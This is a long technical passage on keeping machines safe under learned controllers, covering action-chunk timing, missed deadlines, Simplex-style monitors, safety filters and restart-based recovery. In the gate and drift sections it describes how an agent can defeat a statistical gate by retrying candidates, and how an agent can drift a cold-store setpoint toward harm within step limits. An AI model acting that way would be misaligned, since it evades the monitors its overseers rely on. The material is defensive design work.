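In synchronous execution, the simplest way to use action chunks, the robot executes one chunk, stops, and waits for the next. This keeps the plan fairly up to date, but the robot keeps pausing. In asynchronous execution, the robot continues with the old chunk while the model computes a new one.

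The new chunk may not fit the movement already in progress. If the old plan went above an obstacle and the new one goes below it, switching between them causes a sudden jerk. Averaging the two plans can be worse, because the average may lead straight into the obstacle.

Black and colleagues address this with real-time chunking. If inference takes as long as 15 actions, the robot will execute the next 15 actions of the old chunk before the new one is ready, so the method copies those actions unchanged into the new chunk. The model then fills in the rest to continue smoothly from them. It also takes the old chunk's later actions into account, giving less weight to those further ahead.

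Researchers tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. The 480 trials across all methods took 28 hours. The delay started at about 120 ms, or six actions of 20 ms each, and the researchers then added 100 or 200 ms, which brought the longest delays above 300 ms. Real-time chunking completed work at the same rate at every delay, while stop-and-wait execution became steadily slower. Averaging shook the robot so badly at the two longer delays that its protective stop switched it off.

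The method predicts that the next inference will take as long as the longest recent delay. If it takes longer, the frozen part is too short and the commands may jump at the join. A slew limit close to the motors is still necessary for this case.

#### Masked chunks and predicted images

Even with smooth joins, the camera image used to compute a new chunk is already old by the time the chunk starts. Two later methods address this problem.

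*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* trains the policy to cope with delay. The training ignores errors in the first part of each chunk of actions, which a delayed robot would never execute, and varies the length of that part. The policy learns to produce good later actions while the robot is still following an older plan. In 12 simulated tasks, the success rate fell from 89% without delay to 78% with a delay of four actions. Without the extra training, it fell from 83% to 45%.

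*FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and gives it a prediction of the camera images and joint-sensor readings expected when the new chunk of actions starts. The predictor uses the old image and the movements the robot will make in the meantime. It adds about 3 ms to each inference.

Tests on SmolVLA suggest that delay lowers success rates mainly because the policy acts on old images. When the policy received outdated information and executed each chunk from its first action, it succeeded in 26% of trials with a delay of five actions, and in under 1% with a delay of 20. Correcting only the robot's position raised these figures to 46% and 6%. Adding the predicted image raised them to 74% and 68%.

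| Work | Tasks | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | Six with a real two-armed robot | About 6 to 16 actions, up to more than 300 ms | No loss of work rate |
| *Masked Action Chunking* | Three grasping tasks with a real arm | 122 to 140 ms | Completed 81–94% of the steps, against 75–85% with real-time chunking |
| Lee and colleagues | LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks | Up to about 480 ms | About 96% success, against 94–95% with real-time chunking |
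| Jiang and colleagues | LIBERO | 5 to 20 actions | Success fell from 94% to 89%, against 90% to 74% with real-time chunking |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the policies, robots and definitions of delay differ. Each team also set up the other methods itself when comparing them with its own.

Studies disagree about whether delay harms real-time chunking. Black and colleagues found that longer delays did not, but the method performed clearly worse in the grasping tests with 75 or 150 ms of added delay, and in Jiang and colleagues' simulations. One possible reason is that five of Black and colleagues' six tasks let the robot retry until time ran out. The method also added 55 to 64 ms of computing time in the grasping tests, compared with about 21 ms in Black and colleagues' work. A published tolerance for delay may not carry over to another robot, so engineers should measure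 success again with realistic delays.

### When the buffer runs out

Suppose a policy produces actions in chunks of 50 and the robot executes 50 per second, so each chunk covers one second. Inference normally takes 300 ms, so the first 15 actions of each chunk are out of date when it arrives. The remaining 35 last 0.7 seconds. As soon as a chunk arrives, the robot takes a new image and requests the next one.

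Now suppose the second inference takes 1.2 seconds:

| Time | What happens | Age of the image behind the robot's movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The robot takes an image for chunk A | |
| 0.3 s | A arrives, and the robot starts at its 16th action and requests B | 0.3 s |
| 0.6 s | B is due but doesn't arrive | 0.6 s |
| 1.0 s | A runs out | 1.0 s |
| 1.5 s | B arrives, but its last action was due by 1.3 s, so the robot discards it and requests C | No valid action |
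| 1.8 s | C arrives, and the robot starts at its 16th action | 0.3 s |

The buffer runs out after one second, and the robot then has no valid action for 0.8 seconds. Chunk B arrives during this gap, at 1.5 seconds, but it is useless because it covers only one second and took 1.2 seconds to compute.

An arm that moves at 0.5 metres per second travels 15 centimetres during a normal inference of 0.3 seconds. If someone reaches into its path just after the camera takes the image for A, the hand first appears in the next image, at 0.3 seconds. The chunk based on that image arrives at 0.6 seconds, when the arm has moved 30 centimetres. An asynchronous policy can therefore take twice its inference time to react, even when nothing goes wrong. In the slow case, the arm moves 50 centimetres before it runs out of actions.

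Requesting chunks less often saves computing time but leaves less in reserve. *Same Path, Less Time* gives a condition for the buffer to last. Let H be the number of actions in a chunk, d the number that the robot executes during one inference, and s the number that it executes between receiving a chunk and requesting the next. The robot skips the first d actions, executes s, and needs another d while it waits. So the condition is

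2d + s ≤ H

With H = 50 and d = 15, s can be at most 20. If the robot runs through its plans at twice normal speed, d becomes 30, and even an immediate request (s = 0) comes too late. The condition also assumes that d is constant, so the engineer should set d to the longest delay the buffer has to cover.

#### Timestamps and expiry

To discard old actions, the robot needs to know when each one was due. It can number its images and record the time of each on its own clock. The policy server returns the image number with the chunk. If the image dates from time t₀ and actions are 20 ms apart, action i (counting from zero) is due at

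t₀ + i × 20 ms

The robot starts with the action due now and drops the earlier ones. It must not play the earlier actions quickly to catch up. Only the robot's clock matters, so the two computers don't have to synchronise their clocks.

Starting each action chunk at its first action is an easy mistake to make. In a simulated test in *Same Path, Less Time*, it made the arm repeat movements it had already made, and the success rate fell from 93.5% to 71%.

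The engineer should also set a maximum age for the image behind an action, even if the chunk has more actions left. Suppose the arm may travel at most 20 centimetres on old information. At 0.5 metres per second, actions would have to expire when their image is 0.4 seconds old. But images reach an age of 0.6 seconds in normal operation, so the arm would keep stopping. The engineer would have to speed up inference or limit the arm to about 0.33 metres per second.

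The gate should check the age of the image as well as the arrival of commands. A watchdog next to the motors can't replace the age check, because the buffer keeps sending new messages until it is empty, even if the policy server has crashed.

An arm that receives position commands can usually hold the last commanded position when its actions expire. A machine that receives force commands, as in the simulated tasks of Black and colleagues, needs a backup controller, which the next section covers.

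### A steady stream of actions can still be unsafe

Researchers who work on action chunks often use "real-time" differently from control engineers. Lee and colleagues call execution real-time if the robot always has an action to execute, and they explicitly distinguish this from how quickly it reacts. Jiang and colleagues require execution to be continuous, accurate, smooth and fast. Neither definition limits how long the robot can take to respond to a change, which can determine whether it hits someone.

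Learned policies succeeded less often in tests where objects moved. *Same Path, Less Time* reports that π0.5, a successor to π0, succeeded 95% of the time when objects stayed still. In a related set of tasks where the target moved at only 6 centimetres per second, it succeeded 47.5% of the time, even though the buffer kept the robot moving. When the robot instead stopped to wait for each chunk, the success rate was 40%. Lee and colleagues asked policies trained on still objects to pick something up from a treadmill, and all of them failed. The policies improved after training on 430 demonstrations of that task, so slow reactions weren't the only cause.

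Predicting the next image doesn't solve the safety problem. Jiang and colleagues built their predictor on the assumption that most changes in the image come from the robot's own movement, which is reasonable when the robot is stacking plates. But if a person reaches in after the last image, the predicted image won't show their hand, and the policy will plan as if the space were empty.

The success rates also measure only task completion, so they don't show how often the robot moved dangerously. A robot with a 96% success rate could still hit something, even during a task it completes. If people can come near the arm, a separate sensor should be able to stop it within one control cycle, regardless of what is left in the buffer.

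### How many deadlines a controller may miss

Some machines tolerate an occasional missed deadline but not several in quick succession. In 2001, Guillem Bernat, Alan Burns and Albert Llamosí called such requirements "weakly hard". A common form allows at most m missed deadlines in any K consecutive cycles.

Suppose a machine has an unstable pole at 3 radians per second, and its controller runs every 100 ms. A correction that arrives on time reduces the error to 80% of its previous size. If the controller is late, the machine gets no correction in that cycle and the error grows by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35.

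With at most two misses in any five cycles, the worst change over five cycles is

0.8³ × 1.35² ≈ 0.93

Each on-time cycle multiplies the error by at most 0.8, and each missed deadline multiplies it by at most 1.35. With no more than two misses in every five cycles, the error shrinks by at least about 7% over those five cycles, so the machine is stable. With three misses in five, the factor can reach 0.8² × 1.35³ ≈ 1.57, and the error can grow without limit.

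The limit of two misses in any five cycles gives a guarantee that an average miss rate of 40% would not, because it rules out five misses in a row. If misses happened at random 40% of the time, five in a row would occur about every 16 seconds on average, and each run would make the error about 4.5 times as large. For the same reason, a target such as Zhang and Ma's 2% of missed deadlines can't support this kind of proof on its own.

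Stability also doesn't prove that the machine stays safe. Two misses in a row are allowed, and they increase the error by 82%. A balancing robot leaning by 2 degrees could then reach 3.6 degrees. If it can't recover from more than 3 degrees, it falls over, even though the calculation showed it was stable. The engineer has to check the largest temporary error as well as the long-run trend.

Most machines are harder to analyse than this example. A balancing robot has an angle and a speed that affect each other, so the order of the misses matters, and the engineer has to show that the error shrinks for every permitted sequence. The result can also depend on whether the actuator responds to a miss by keeping the last command, switching to zero or applying the late command.

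The proof also requires knowing how the controller responds to each error. For a conventional controller or a very small network, an engineer may be able to show that every on-time command reduces the error. Nobody can currently show this for a policy with billions of parameters. For such an agent, it makes more sense to apply the proof to a gate combined with a verified backup controller. The gate counts the agent's missed deadlines, and if a third occurs within five cycles, the backup controller must supply the command in that same cycle.

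### Repeatable answers and punctual answers

Language models usually choose each token at random from the likely ones. Operators can make the model always take the most likely token instead, but the same prompt can still produce different answers on a shared server.

Rounding can make an agent respond differently to the same input depending on how busy its server is. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Servers combine requests from several users into a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the GPU divides up its sums. The differences are normally tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too. For example, an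 agent could request 18.0 °C when the server is quiet and 18.5 °C when it's busy.

In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large model 1,000 times with random choice switched off and got 80 different answers. When they used batch-invariant computation, which does the sums for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

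This is useful for testing and for investigating accidents, because engineers can reproduce what the model did. But it removes only the differences caused by batching. A new software version, a different type of GPU, or a slightly different input can still change the answer, and a robot's camera never records exactly the same image twice.

Repeatable outputs can also make a robot move more smoothly. *Same Path, Less Time* removes the randomness from policies like π0 by computing each chunk of actions in one fixed step. For SmolVLA, this reduced jerky commands by about half and raised success from 53% to 80.5%. The single step also shortened the inference delay, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

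With batch-invariant computation, a server gives the same answer to the same request, but its response time can still vary. A request may take 1.5 seconds when the server is idle and 9 seconds when it has to wait in a queue. Batch-invariant calculations are often slower than normal ones, so they can cause more missed deadlines.

In an asynchronous system, the robot's actions also depend on when the model's output arrives, even if the model always gives the same output for the same input. The robot starts at the 16th action if a chunk of actions arrives after 300 ms, but at the 26th if the same chunk arrives after 500 ms. To reproduce a fault, engineers therefore need a log of when each chunk arrived, as well as the images and the model's output.

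## Switching to a backup controller in time

A backup controller is useful only if it takes over early enough. If a cart is 30 centimetres from a wall and needs 50 to stop, even a verified braking program can't prevent the collision. The rule for taking control away from the agent therefore has to account for everything the agent could still do before the backup takes effect.

### The Simplex architecture

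In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues designed an architecture called Simplex to let engineers try new control software on a working machine. It became the model for runtime assurance, which means keeping a machine safe by supervising its software while it runs, without first proving that software correct. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues compare Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene.

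Simplex has three parts: the agent, a simple backup controller and a monitor, which can be part of the gate. They repeat the same steps in every cycle:

1. The monitor reads the state of the machine, such as its position and speed.
2. The agent proposes a command.
3. The monitor works out which states the machine could reach before the backup could take effect.
4. If the backup could keep the machine safe from all of those states, the monitor passes the agent's command. Otherwise the backup takes over.

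A state is recoverable if the backup can keep the machine safe from then on. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) define a set of recoverable states as one that contains no unsafe states and in which the backup's next command always keeps the machine inside the set. A cart driving fast near a wall may be in a safe state, since it hasn't hit anything, but not a recoverable one.

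Engineers have a standard way to find such a set for machines they can describe with linear equations. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses an optimisation program that designs the backup together with a quantity that behaves like energy and always falls while the backup is in control. If every state in which this quantity is below 1 is safe, then all those states are recoverable. The monitor only has to calculate the quantity and check whether it is below 1.

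The safety argument depends on the monitor, the backup, the sensors and the model of the machine, but not on the agent. Engineers can therefore use Simplex with a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

### The switching condition

After the monitor approves a command, it can't withdraw control from the agent until the next check, and the backup then needs time to take effect. The monitor can therefore leave the agent in control only if the machine will stay safe and end in a recoverable state whatever the agent commands during one check period plus the switching delay.

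For a cart driving towards a wall, let v be its speed, a the greatest acceleration that the agent can command, b the braking rate, and τ the check period plus the switching delay. The agent may stay in control while the distance to the wall is greater than

v·τ + a·τ²/2 + (v + a·τ)² / (2b)

The first two terms are the distance the cart covers before the backup takes effect if the agent accelerates as hard as it can. The last term is the braking distance from the higher speed.

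Suppose the cart is moving at 1 m/s, can accelerate at 3 m/s² and can brake at 1.6 m/s². The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and switching takes another 0.05 seconds. In those 0.15 seconds, the cart could travel 0.18 metres and speed up to 1.45 m/s, and it would then need another 0.66 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch when the wall is 0.84 metres away, although the cart could stop within 0.31 metres if it braked immediately.

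A slew limit on the agent's speed commands reduces this distance, because the monitor no longer has to allow for such hard acceleration:

| Greatest acceleration the agent can command | Distance at which the monitor must switch at 1 m/s | Fastest the agent may drive 0.6 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² (the motor's own limit) | 0.84 m | 0.75 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s² (slew limit in the gate) | 0.52 m | 1.10 m/s |

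With the slew limit, the agent can't speed up as quickly, but it can drive almost 50% faster near the wall. Checking twice as often without a slew limit would help less, since the monitor would still have to switch at 0.64 metres. The slew limit should restrict only speeding up, and the backup's braking commands must not pass through it.

The formula assumes the worst possible command. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, also describes less cautious methods. If the machine behaves predictably, the monitor can simulate the agent's actual command for one period and check whether the machine stays in the recoverable set. If the model of the machine is uncertain, the monitor can compute all the states the command might lead to. Checking the actual command lets the agent drive closer to the wall, as long as it isn't about to accelerate. But the agent may send another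 command during the switching delay, so the monitor must still assume the worst command for that time or hold the approved command until the backup takes over.

### Why predicting collisions is not enough

Some monitors predict whether the agent will hit something within a fixed time, and switch to the backup controller if so. Miller and colleagues show that this can fail. If the cart moves at 2 m/s and the monitor predicts half a second ahead, it switches when the wall is 1 metre away. The cart needs 1.25 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s with the backup in control.

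A longer prediction would save this cart, but no single length works for every machine, because with some machines a collision can become unavoidable long before it happens. The monitor should therefore check whether the machine will leave the recoverable set.

In 2022, Musau and colleagues tested collision prediction on a one-tenth-scale racing car steered around a track by learned controllers. In each control period, the car's computer calculated everywhere the car could go over a short time if the steering stayed the same. If any of those positions touched a wall or an obstacle, a controller designed to avoid obstacles took over.

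Musau and colleagues describe the guarantees as provable, but Miller and colleagues list the study among those whose method doesn't guarantee safety. Miller and colleagues are right about the logic, because the calculation shows only that the car won't hit anything in the predicted time, provided the model is accurate. It doesn't show that the backup can avoid a collision afterwards. On a known track with stationary obstacles, a prediction that covers the backup's whole avoidance manoeuvre would probably show this too.

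### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the agent stayed switched off until a person enabled it again. A monitor that returns control automatically needs a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it, or the two controllers may alternate rapidly.

At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, Phan and colleagues' simulated rover switched to its backup controller if the next command would bring it within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The agent got control back only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away, which guaranteed it several steps before the backup could take over again. Musau and colleagues instead required the agent to propose safe commands for 25 control periods in a row, or 1.25 seconds, before it regained control.

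Neither rule stops an agent that causes a switch every few seconds. An engineer can count the switches and require a person to re-enable the agent after, say, the third in an hour.

### Correcting commands with a safety filter

A full switch ignores the agent completely, even if its command was only slightly too fast. A safety filter instead replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. The usual kind relies on a control barrier function, a number h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows only commands for which

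rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The machine may approach the edge, but only ever more slowly, so it never crosses it.

If the cart could change speed instantly, h could be the distance to the wall, and the condition would limit speed to α times that distance. With α = 2 per second, the limit 0.4 metres from the wall is 0.8 m/s. The filter would reduce a request for 1 m/s to 0.8 m/s and leave a request for 0.5 m/s unchanged.

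A real cart needs time to slow down, and this filter ignores that. At 2 m/s it first intervenes 1 metre from the wall, so the cart hits the wall just as it did with the half-second prediction. The engineer has to subtract the braking distance, which makes h the distance to the wall minus v²/(2b). The filter then limits the cart's acceleration to at most

b × (α·h/v − 1)

At 1 m/s and half a metre from the wall, h is 0.19 metres, and the cart has to brake at 1.0 m/s² or more. When h reaches zero, the formula requires full braking at b, which the cart can deliver.

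#### When the actuator is slew-limited

Even this version assumes that the brakes reach full force immediately. If the actuator has a slew limit, where the cart stops also depends on its current acceleration, so the state must include acceleration. The filter then limits how fast the acceleration may change, and its barrier function must allow at least one change that the actuator can make. The recoverable set in Simplex needs the same correction.

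Suppose the cart's acceleration can change by at most 8 m/s² per second. If the cart is moving at 1 m/s and already accelerating at the agent's limit of 0.5 m/s², the monitor has to switch 0.70 metres from the wall, compared with 0.52 metres if acceleration could change instantly. If the agent may accelerate at 3 m/s², the distance rises from 0.84 metres to 2.33, because the cart keeps speeding up for almost 0.4 seconds after the backup takes over. Limiting the agent's acceleration is therefore especially useful when the brakes respond slowly.

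#### Choosing between a switch and a filter

A filter interferes with the agent less and usually makes the machine move more smoothly. But it has to find the closest safe command within a guaranteed time in every cycle, and it needs an accurate model of how each command changes h. It also needs a margin so that the barrier condition holds between checks. Miller and colleagues note that barrier functions can be hard to construct when engineers don't know the unsafe regions in advance.

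A switch is easier to review than a filter because it needs only one verified controller and a test for when to use it. A machine with a filter also needs a backup controller, since the filter has nothing to correct when an inference is late and no command arrives.

### Two studies of learned switching

Phan and colleagues published Neural Simplex in 2020. Their agent for the rover was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, much smaller than current robot policies. While the backup was in control, the software kept computing the action the network would have output, simulated the result and retrained the network on it.

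The rover started from 10,000 random positions, and the backup took over in 456 of those runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the network from another 1,000 starting positions, without the backup. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After about 71,000 retraining updates, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs and reached the target in 970.

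Phan and colleagues' second machine was a simulated insulin pump for people with diabetes. The controller can't take back insulin it has already delivered, so the backup can only switch the pump off. A state is recoverable if blood sugar won't fall too low after the pump is switched off. They deliberately undertrained the first network, which proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 updates, it didn't propose an unrecoverable dose in any run.

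A third experiment, with a balancing pendulum, compared ways to train an agent behind a monitor. In one method, the software replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's command and trained the network on the replacement. All the networks trained this way proposed unrecoverable commands in each of 1,000 test runs. When the software instead penalised the network for its own unrecoverable commands, the network proposed none. Engineers should therefore penalise the agent for its own requests, as they should when training with a gate.

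Miller and colleagues worked on a different problem: cautious monitors switch too often. A monitor that guards the recoverable set will intervene even if the agent is about to turn away by itself. In 2023 they trained a neural network to decide when to switch. The network earned one point for each step the untrusted controller was in control, and any collision lost it more points than a whole run could earn. For a run of 400 steps, their formula gives a penalty of about 1,500 points.

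They compared the trained switch with one that computed reachable states, in 100 simulated runs of each task:

| Task | Untrusted controller in control, computed switch | Untrusted controller in control, trained switch |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 19.5% | 65.3% |
| Following a vehicle | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| Following a vehicle past an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Following an aircraft among obstacles | 48.1% | 89.0% |
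| Four aircraft following a leader | 53.8% | 46.8% |

Neither switch allowed a collision in these runs. The trained switch was also faster, taking 3 to 6 milliseconds per decision, while the computed one took up to 876. A slow monitor has to switch earlier, because its computing time adds to the switching delay.

Miller and colleagues prove that the best switching policy under their reward is safe if any safe policy exists. But training isn't guaranteed to find that policy, and 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%. A trained switch also puts a neural network into the one component that was supposed to be simple enough to verify. A more sensible design would let the network request early switches and keep a conventional monitor that can overrule it.

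### When the monitor can't see the whole state

So far we have assumed that the monitor knows the machine's state. Real monitors estimate it from imperfect sensors, so a safety case that covers only the gate can fail. In a theoretical draft, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when such a safety case holds.

Engineers want to be able to replace the agent without repeating the safety argument. Wan and colleagues start from two main premises. Every command to the actuator must pass through the gate. Someone must also have shown at design time, with at most a small residual risk, that the machine stays safe if it executes a command only when the backup can still recover afterward, and uses the backup otherwise.

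Their counterexample is a gate that tests each proposed command statistically and wrongly accepts an unsafe one 5% of the time. That may sound tolerable for a single command. But many agents try again after a refusal, or generate several candidates and pick one that passes. If ten unsafe candidates each get an independent 5% chance, the probability that the gate accepts at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

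and with 50 candidates it is 92%. The agent doesn't need to be malicious. The number depends on how the errors are related, however. If the gate makes the same error for every candidate, ten attempts are no worse than one, and if its errors never coincide, the probability is 50%.

A cap on message rate limits this effect. With at most three attempts, the probability in the independent case is 14%. An engineer could also divide the permitted error by the number of attempts. But with either method, the safety case depends on how often the agent tries.

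Wan and colleagues propose a fix that works for any number of attempts. The gate calculates a range of states that contains the true state throughout the run with high probability. It then uses a deterministic calculation to permit only commands that are safe in every state in that range. The total risk is at most the chance that the range misses the true state, plus the risk left over from design time. Repeated attempts don't raise this limit, because the set of permitted commands doesn't depend on what the agent proposes.

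For the cart, this means using the shortest distance to the wall and the highest speed that the sensor errors allow. If the cart measures its distance as 1 metre with an error of up to 10 centimetres, the monitor should assume 0.9 metres. A gate with fixed range and slew limits already decides the way Wan and colleagues recommend, so the weak point is usually the sensor readings.

Such ranges must hold for all measurements at once and for the whole run. If a machine has 13 independent measurements and each range is right 95% of the time, all 13 are right only 51% of the time. At 20 checks per second, a one-in-a-million chance of error per check adds up to a chance of up to about 7% per hour.

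Better calculations can't help if the sensors don't distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance that the gate permits an unsafe command in the dangerous situation, and β is the chance that it refuses a particular useful command in the safe one. The term δ measures how well the sensors distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose δ is 0.3 for a dusty camera looking down an aisle. A gate that lets the robot drive ahead in 90% of clear aisles will then let it drive ahead in at least 60% of blocked ones.

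The hidden obstacle in front of Or's warehouse robot is the extreme case, with δ = 0. The engineer can rule out the dangerous situation by design, for example by fencing off the aisle. The gate can also permit only commands that are safe in both situations, such as driving slowly enough to stop within the distance visible to the sensors. If no such command exists, the backup has to take over.

The mathematics is convincing, and planners do behave as the counterexample describes. The second premise is the hard one to satisfy, because someone still has to work out which commands are recoverable in each state. Wan and colleagues leave that to others, and their theorem covers only a single gate. In classic Simplex, the monitor knows the exact state and judges one command per cycle by a fixed rule, so the problem with repeated attempts doesn't arise.

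### Restarting from trusted code

The monitor and backup can't protect the machine if an attacker, or an agent that can run programs, takes over the computer they run on. Abdi and colleagues' design restarts that computer often enough that nobody who takes it over has time to cause damage, and it doesn't try to detect the takeover.

After each restart, the computer loads its software from read-only memory and keeps its network and other external connections switched off. The backup controller runs the machine while the software calculates when the next restart must happen. The software sends that time to a separate hardware timer, which accepts only one setting per cycle. Then the computer opens its connections and starts the main controller. When the timer expires, it restarts the computer, whatever the software is doing.

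The restart time is safe if three conditions hold:

1. The machine stays safe until the reboot is complete, even if an attacker chooses every command.
2. The backup can then keep it safe for a certain time.
3. At the end of that time, the machine is in a recoverable state.

This is the Simplex switching condition with longer times. The time until the next restart replaces the check period, and the reboot time replaces the switching delay. If the machine is so close to danger that no restart time meets the conditions, the connections stay off and the backup stays in control until a restart time meets them.

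The method relies on the machine's inertia. Suppose a warehouse is at 20 °C and must stay below 30 °C. The heater can warm it by 0.5 °C a minute, and heat stored in the heater adds another 1 °C after it switches off. An attacker would need 18 minutes to make reaching 30 °C unavoidable. If a reboot takes one minute, the computer has to start rebooting within 17 minutes.

The cart leaves much less time for a reboot. If it is moving at 1 m/s and the wall is 5 metres away, an agent that accelerates it at 3 m/s² makes a collision unavoidable after 0.76 seconds. A slew limit of 0.5 m/s² extends that to 2.3 seconds. The computer has to finish rebooting within that time, which rules out most computers that run large models. The slew limit also has to be on separate hardware, since an attacker could remove it from the computer being restarted.

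Abdi and colleagues tested a prototype on a laboratory helicopter that can move in three ways and on a simulated warehouse heating system, using several emulated attacks. They found that restarts had almost no effect on slow systems such as heating but a larger effect on unstable ones such as aircraft.

The guarantee assumes the sensors report correct values and the stored software contains no malicious code. It already allows for a malicious main controller, so it also covers an agent that makes bad decisions. But a restart doesn't correct what the agent has learned, so the agent may repeat the same mistake after each one.

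### Bounded-time recovery

A larger machine may have many computers, and restarting all of them whenever one might be faulty would be wasteful. *Fault Tolerance and the Five-Second Rule* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2015) proposed bounded-time recovery for such systems, in which the computers may produce wrong outputs after a fault, but only for a fixed maximum time. *Bounded-time recovery for distributed real-time systems* (Gandhi, Roth and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to crashes by moving a crashed computer's tasks to working ones.

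A compromised computer is harder to handle, because it can keep running and send false commands. *REBOUND* (Gandhi, Roth and colleagues, 2021) runs copies of each task on different computers and compares the outputs. When a computer detects a fault, it sends evidence to the others, and each checks the evidence itself. They then all switch to a plan that excludes the faulty computer.

In one example, four computers control a chemical reactor. They run a pressure alarm, burner control, valve control and a monitoring display. When one computer fails, the others stop running the display. When a second fails, the remaining two also stop controlling the valve but keep running the alarm and burner control.

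Gandhi and colleagues list how quickly various systems have to recover:

| System | Recovery time |
|---|---|
| DC/DC power converter | 20 microseconds |
| Electronic throttle | 5 ms |
| Traction control | 20 ms |
| Steering of an autonomous vehicle | 50 ms |
| Energy-efficient building control | 500 ms |

They concede that some of these times may be too short for a practical defence. In a simulated attack on the cruise control of a Volvo XC90, the car's network malfunctioned for tens of milliseconds before it recovered. Such a recovery would be fast enough for many functions in a car, but not for a power converter. The half-second for buildings seems very cautious compared with the hours that Joo and Kim's test chamber takes to respond, so an engineer should calculate the time to harm for the actual machine.

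An attacker can also wait until the system has almost recovered and then attack another computer. If a vat can withstand 5 seconds of wrong commands and an attacker could take over four computers one after another, each recovery has to finish within 1.25 seconds. *GeoShield* (2025) extends the method to systems spread over several regions. Within the recovery time, such a system either resumes correct operation or enters a safe mode. *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to groups of robots, which can affect each other physically as well as by sending messages.

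If two computers run the same policy and both request the same dangerous movement, comparing their outputs won't reveal the problem. REBOUND also assumes that each task always gives the same output for the same input, but many learned agents don't. The method is therefore better suited to protecting the gate, the monitor and the backup than to supervising the agent.

### When stopping is not safe

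The cart's backup only has to brake, but some other machines are in danger if they stop, and others can't stop at all. Pandya, Bland and colleagues make this point about language-model agents in *From Refusal to Recovery*. Safeguards for these agents usually just block a bad output, but if an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at speed, blocking its command doesn't prevent the crash.

Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model both to detect danger and to choose the evasive action. In their simulation, the car drives at a constant 10 m/s and the agent can only steer, so the backup has to find a way around the obstacles. They report that the model reliably steered agents away from collisions, but as with any trained monitor, there is no proof that it always will.

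A car braking at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s travels 75 metres before it stops. On a bend, the backup controller has to steer the whole way, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. The backup therefore needs to know where the lane goes and, ideally, where the hard shoulder is. If it gets this information from the agent's cameras and networks, it may fail together with the agent.

One solution is to prepare the escape in advance. In black-box Simplex, a variant described by Miller and colleagues, the backup always has a precomputed sequence of moves that keeps the system safe indefinitely. A car, for example, could store a path that ends with it stopped on the hard shoulder. The monitor would accept the agent's next command only if it had already checked that a new escape path from the resulting state was safe. Otherwise the car would follow the stored path. Because these checks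 rely on the latest view of the road, the monitor also has to allow for other vehicles that might move into the path.

A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. In Miller and colleagues' simulations, the backup for an aircraft following another one flies on without accelerating and follows a point behind the leader. An aircraft on its own could circle. At 60 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the circle is about 1.3 kilometres across, so the aircraft is in a recoverable state only if it has that much clear space. The backup or a person also has to land it before the fuel runs out.

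A walking robot can fall over if its motors freeze in the middle of a step. A simple model treats the robot as a weight on a massless leg. To come to rest, the robot has to put its foot a certain distance ahead of its centre of mass. That distance is its speed divided by √(g/h), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of the centre of mass. At 0.8 m/s and a height of 1 metre, the distance is about 26 centimetres. If the foot on the ground reaches only 12 centimetres ahead, the backup controller has to make the robot take at least one more step. That step requires working motors, balance sensing and a clear place to put the foot, so cutting the power would make the robot fall.

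## Harm done within the limits

A backup controller takes over when a command would leave the machine unable to recover. But an agent can also cause harm through a series of commands that each look harmless, because limiting how fast a setpoint changes doesn't limit how far it can eventually move. A setpoint that may change by 0.1 units a minute can move 144 units in a day.

The slew limit still gives operators time to intervene. If the dangerous range begins 30 units from the current value, the agent needs five hours to reach it. An operator who checks the value every hour has plenty of time to notice the change, but the delay doesn't help if nobody looks until the next morning.

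### Slow drift

An agent that manages a cold store and has the goal of saving electricity might raise the setpoint by 0.1 °C one night. The food stays frozen and power use falls, so the agent does the same every night after that. After 60 nights, the setpoint has risen from −18 °C to −12 °C. No sensible limit on the size of a step, or on the change per hour or per day, would prevent this. An alarm that compares each day with the day before would not go off either.

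A cumulative limit measured from a fixed baseline, like the one on Joo and Kim's air-handling plant, prevents this. A 1 °C limit would have kept the setpoint at or below −17 °C.

A fixed range around a baseline also stops the agent from following legitimate changes. A heating system might need water at 35 °C in mild weather and 65 °C in a hard frost. If the agent may move only 10 °C either side of 50 °C, the building is cold in the frost and wastes energy in mild weather. The engineer could let the baseline follow the outdoor temperature and allow 5 °C either side of it. To do this, the engineer must know how much heat the building needs and have an outdoor sensor that the agent can't influence.

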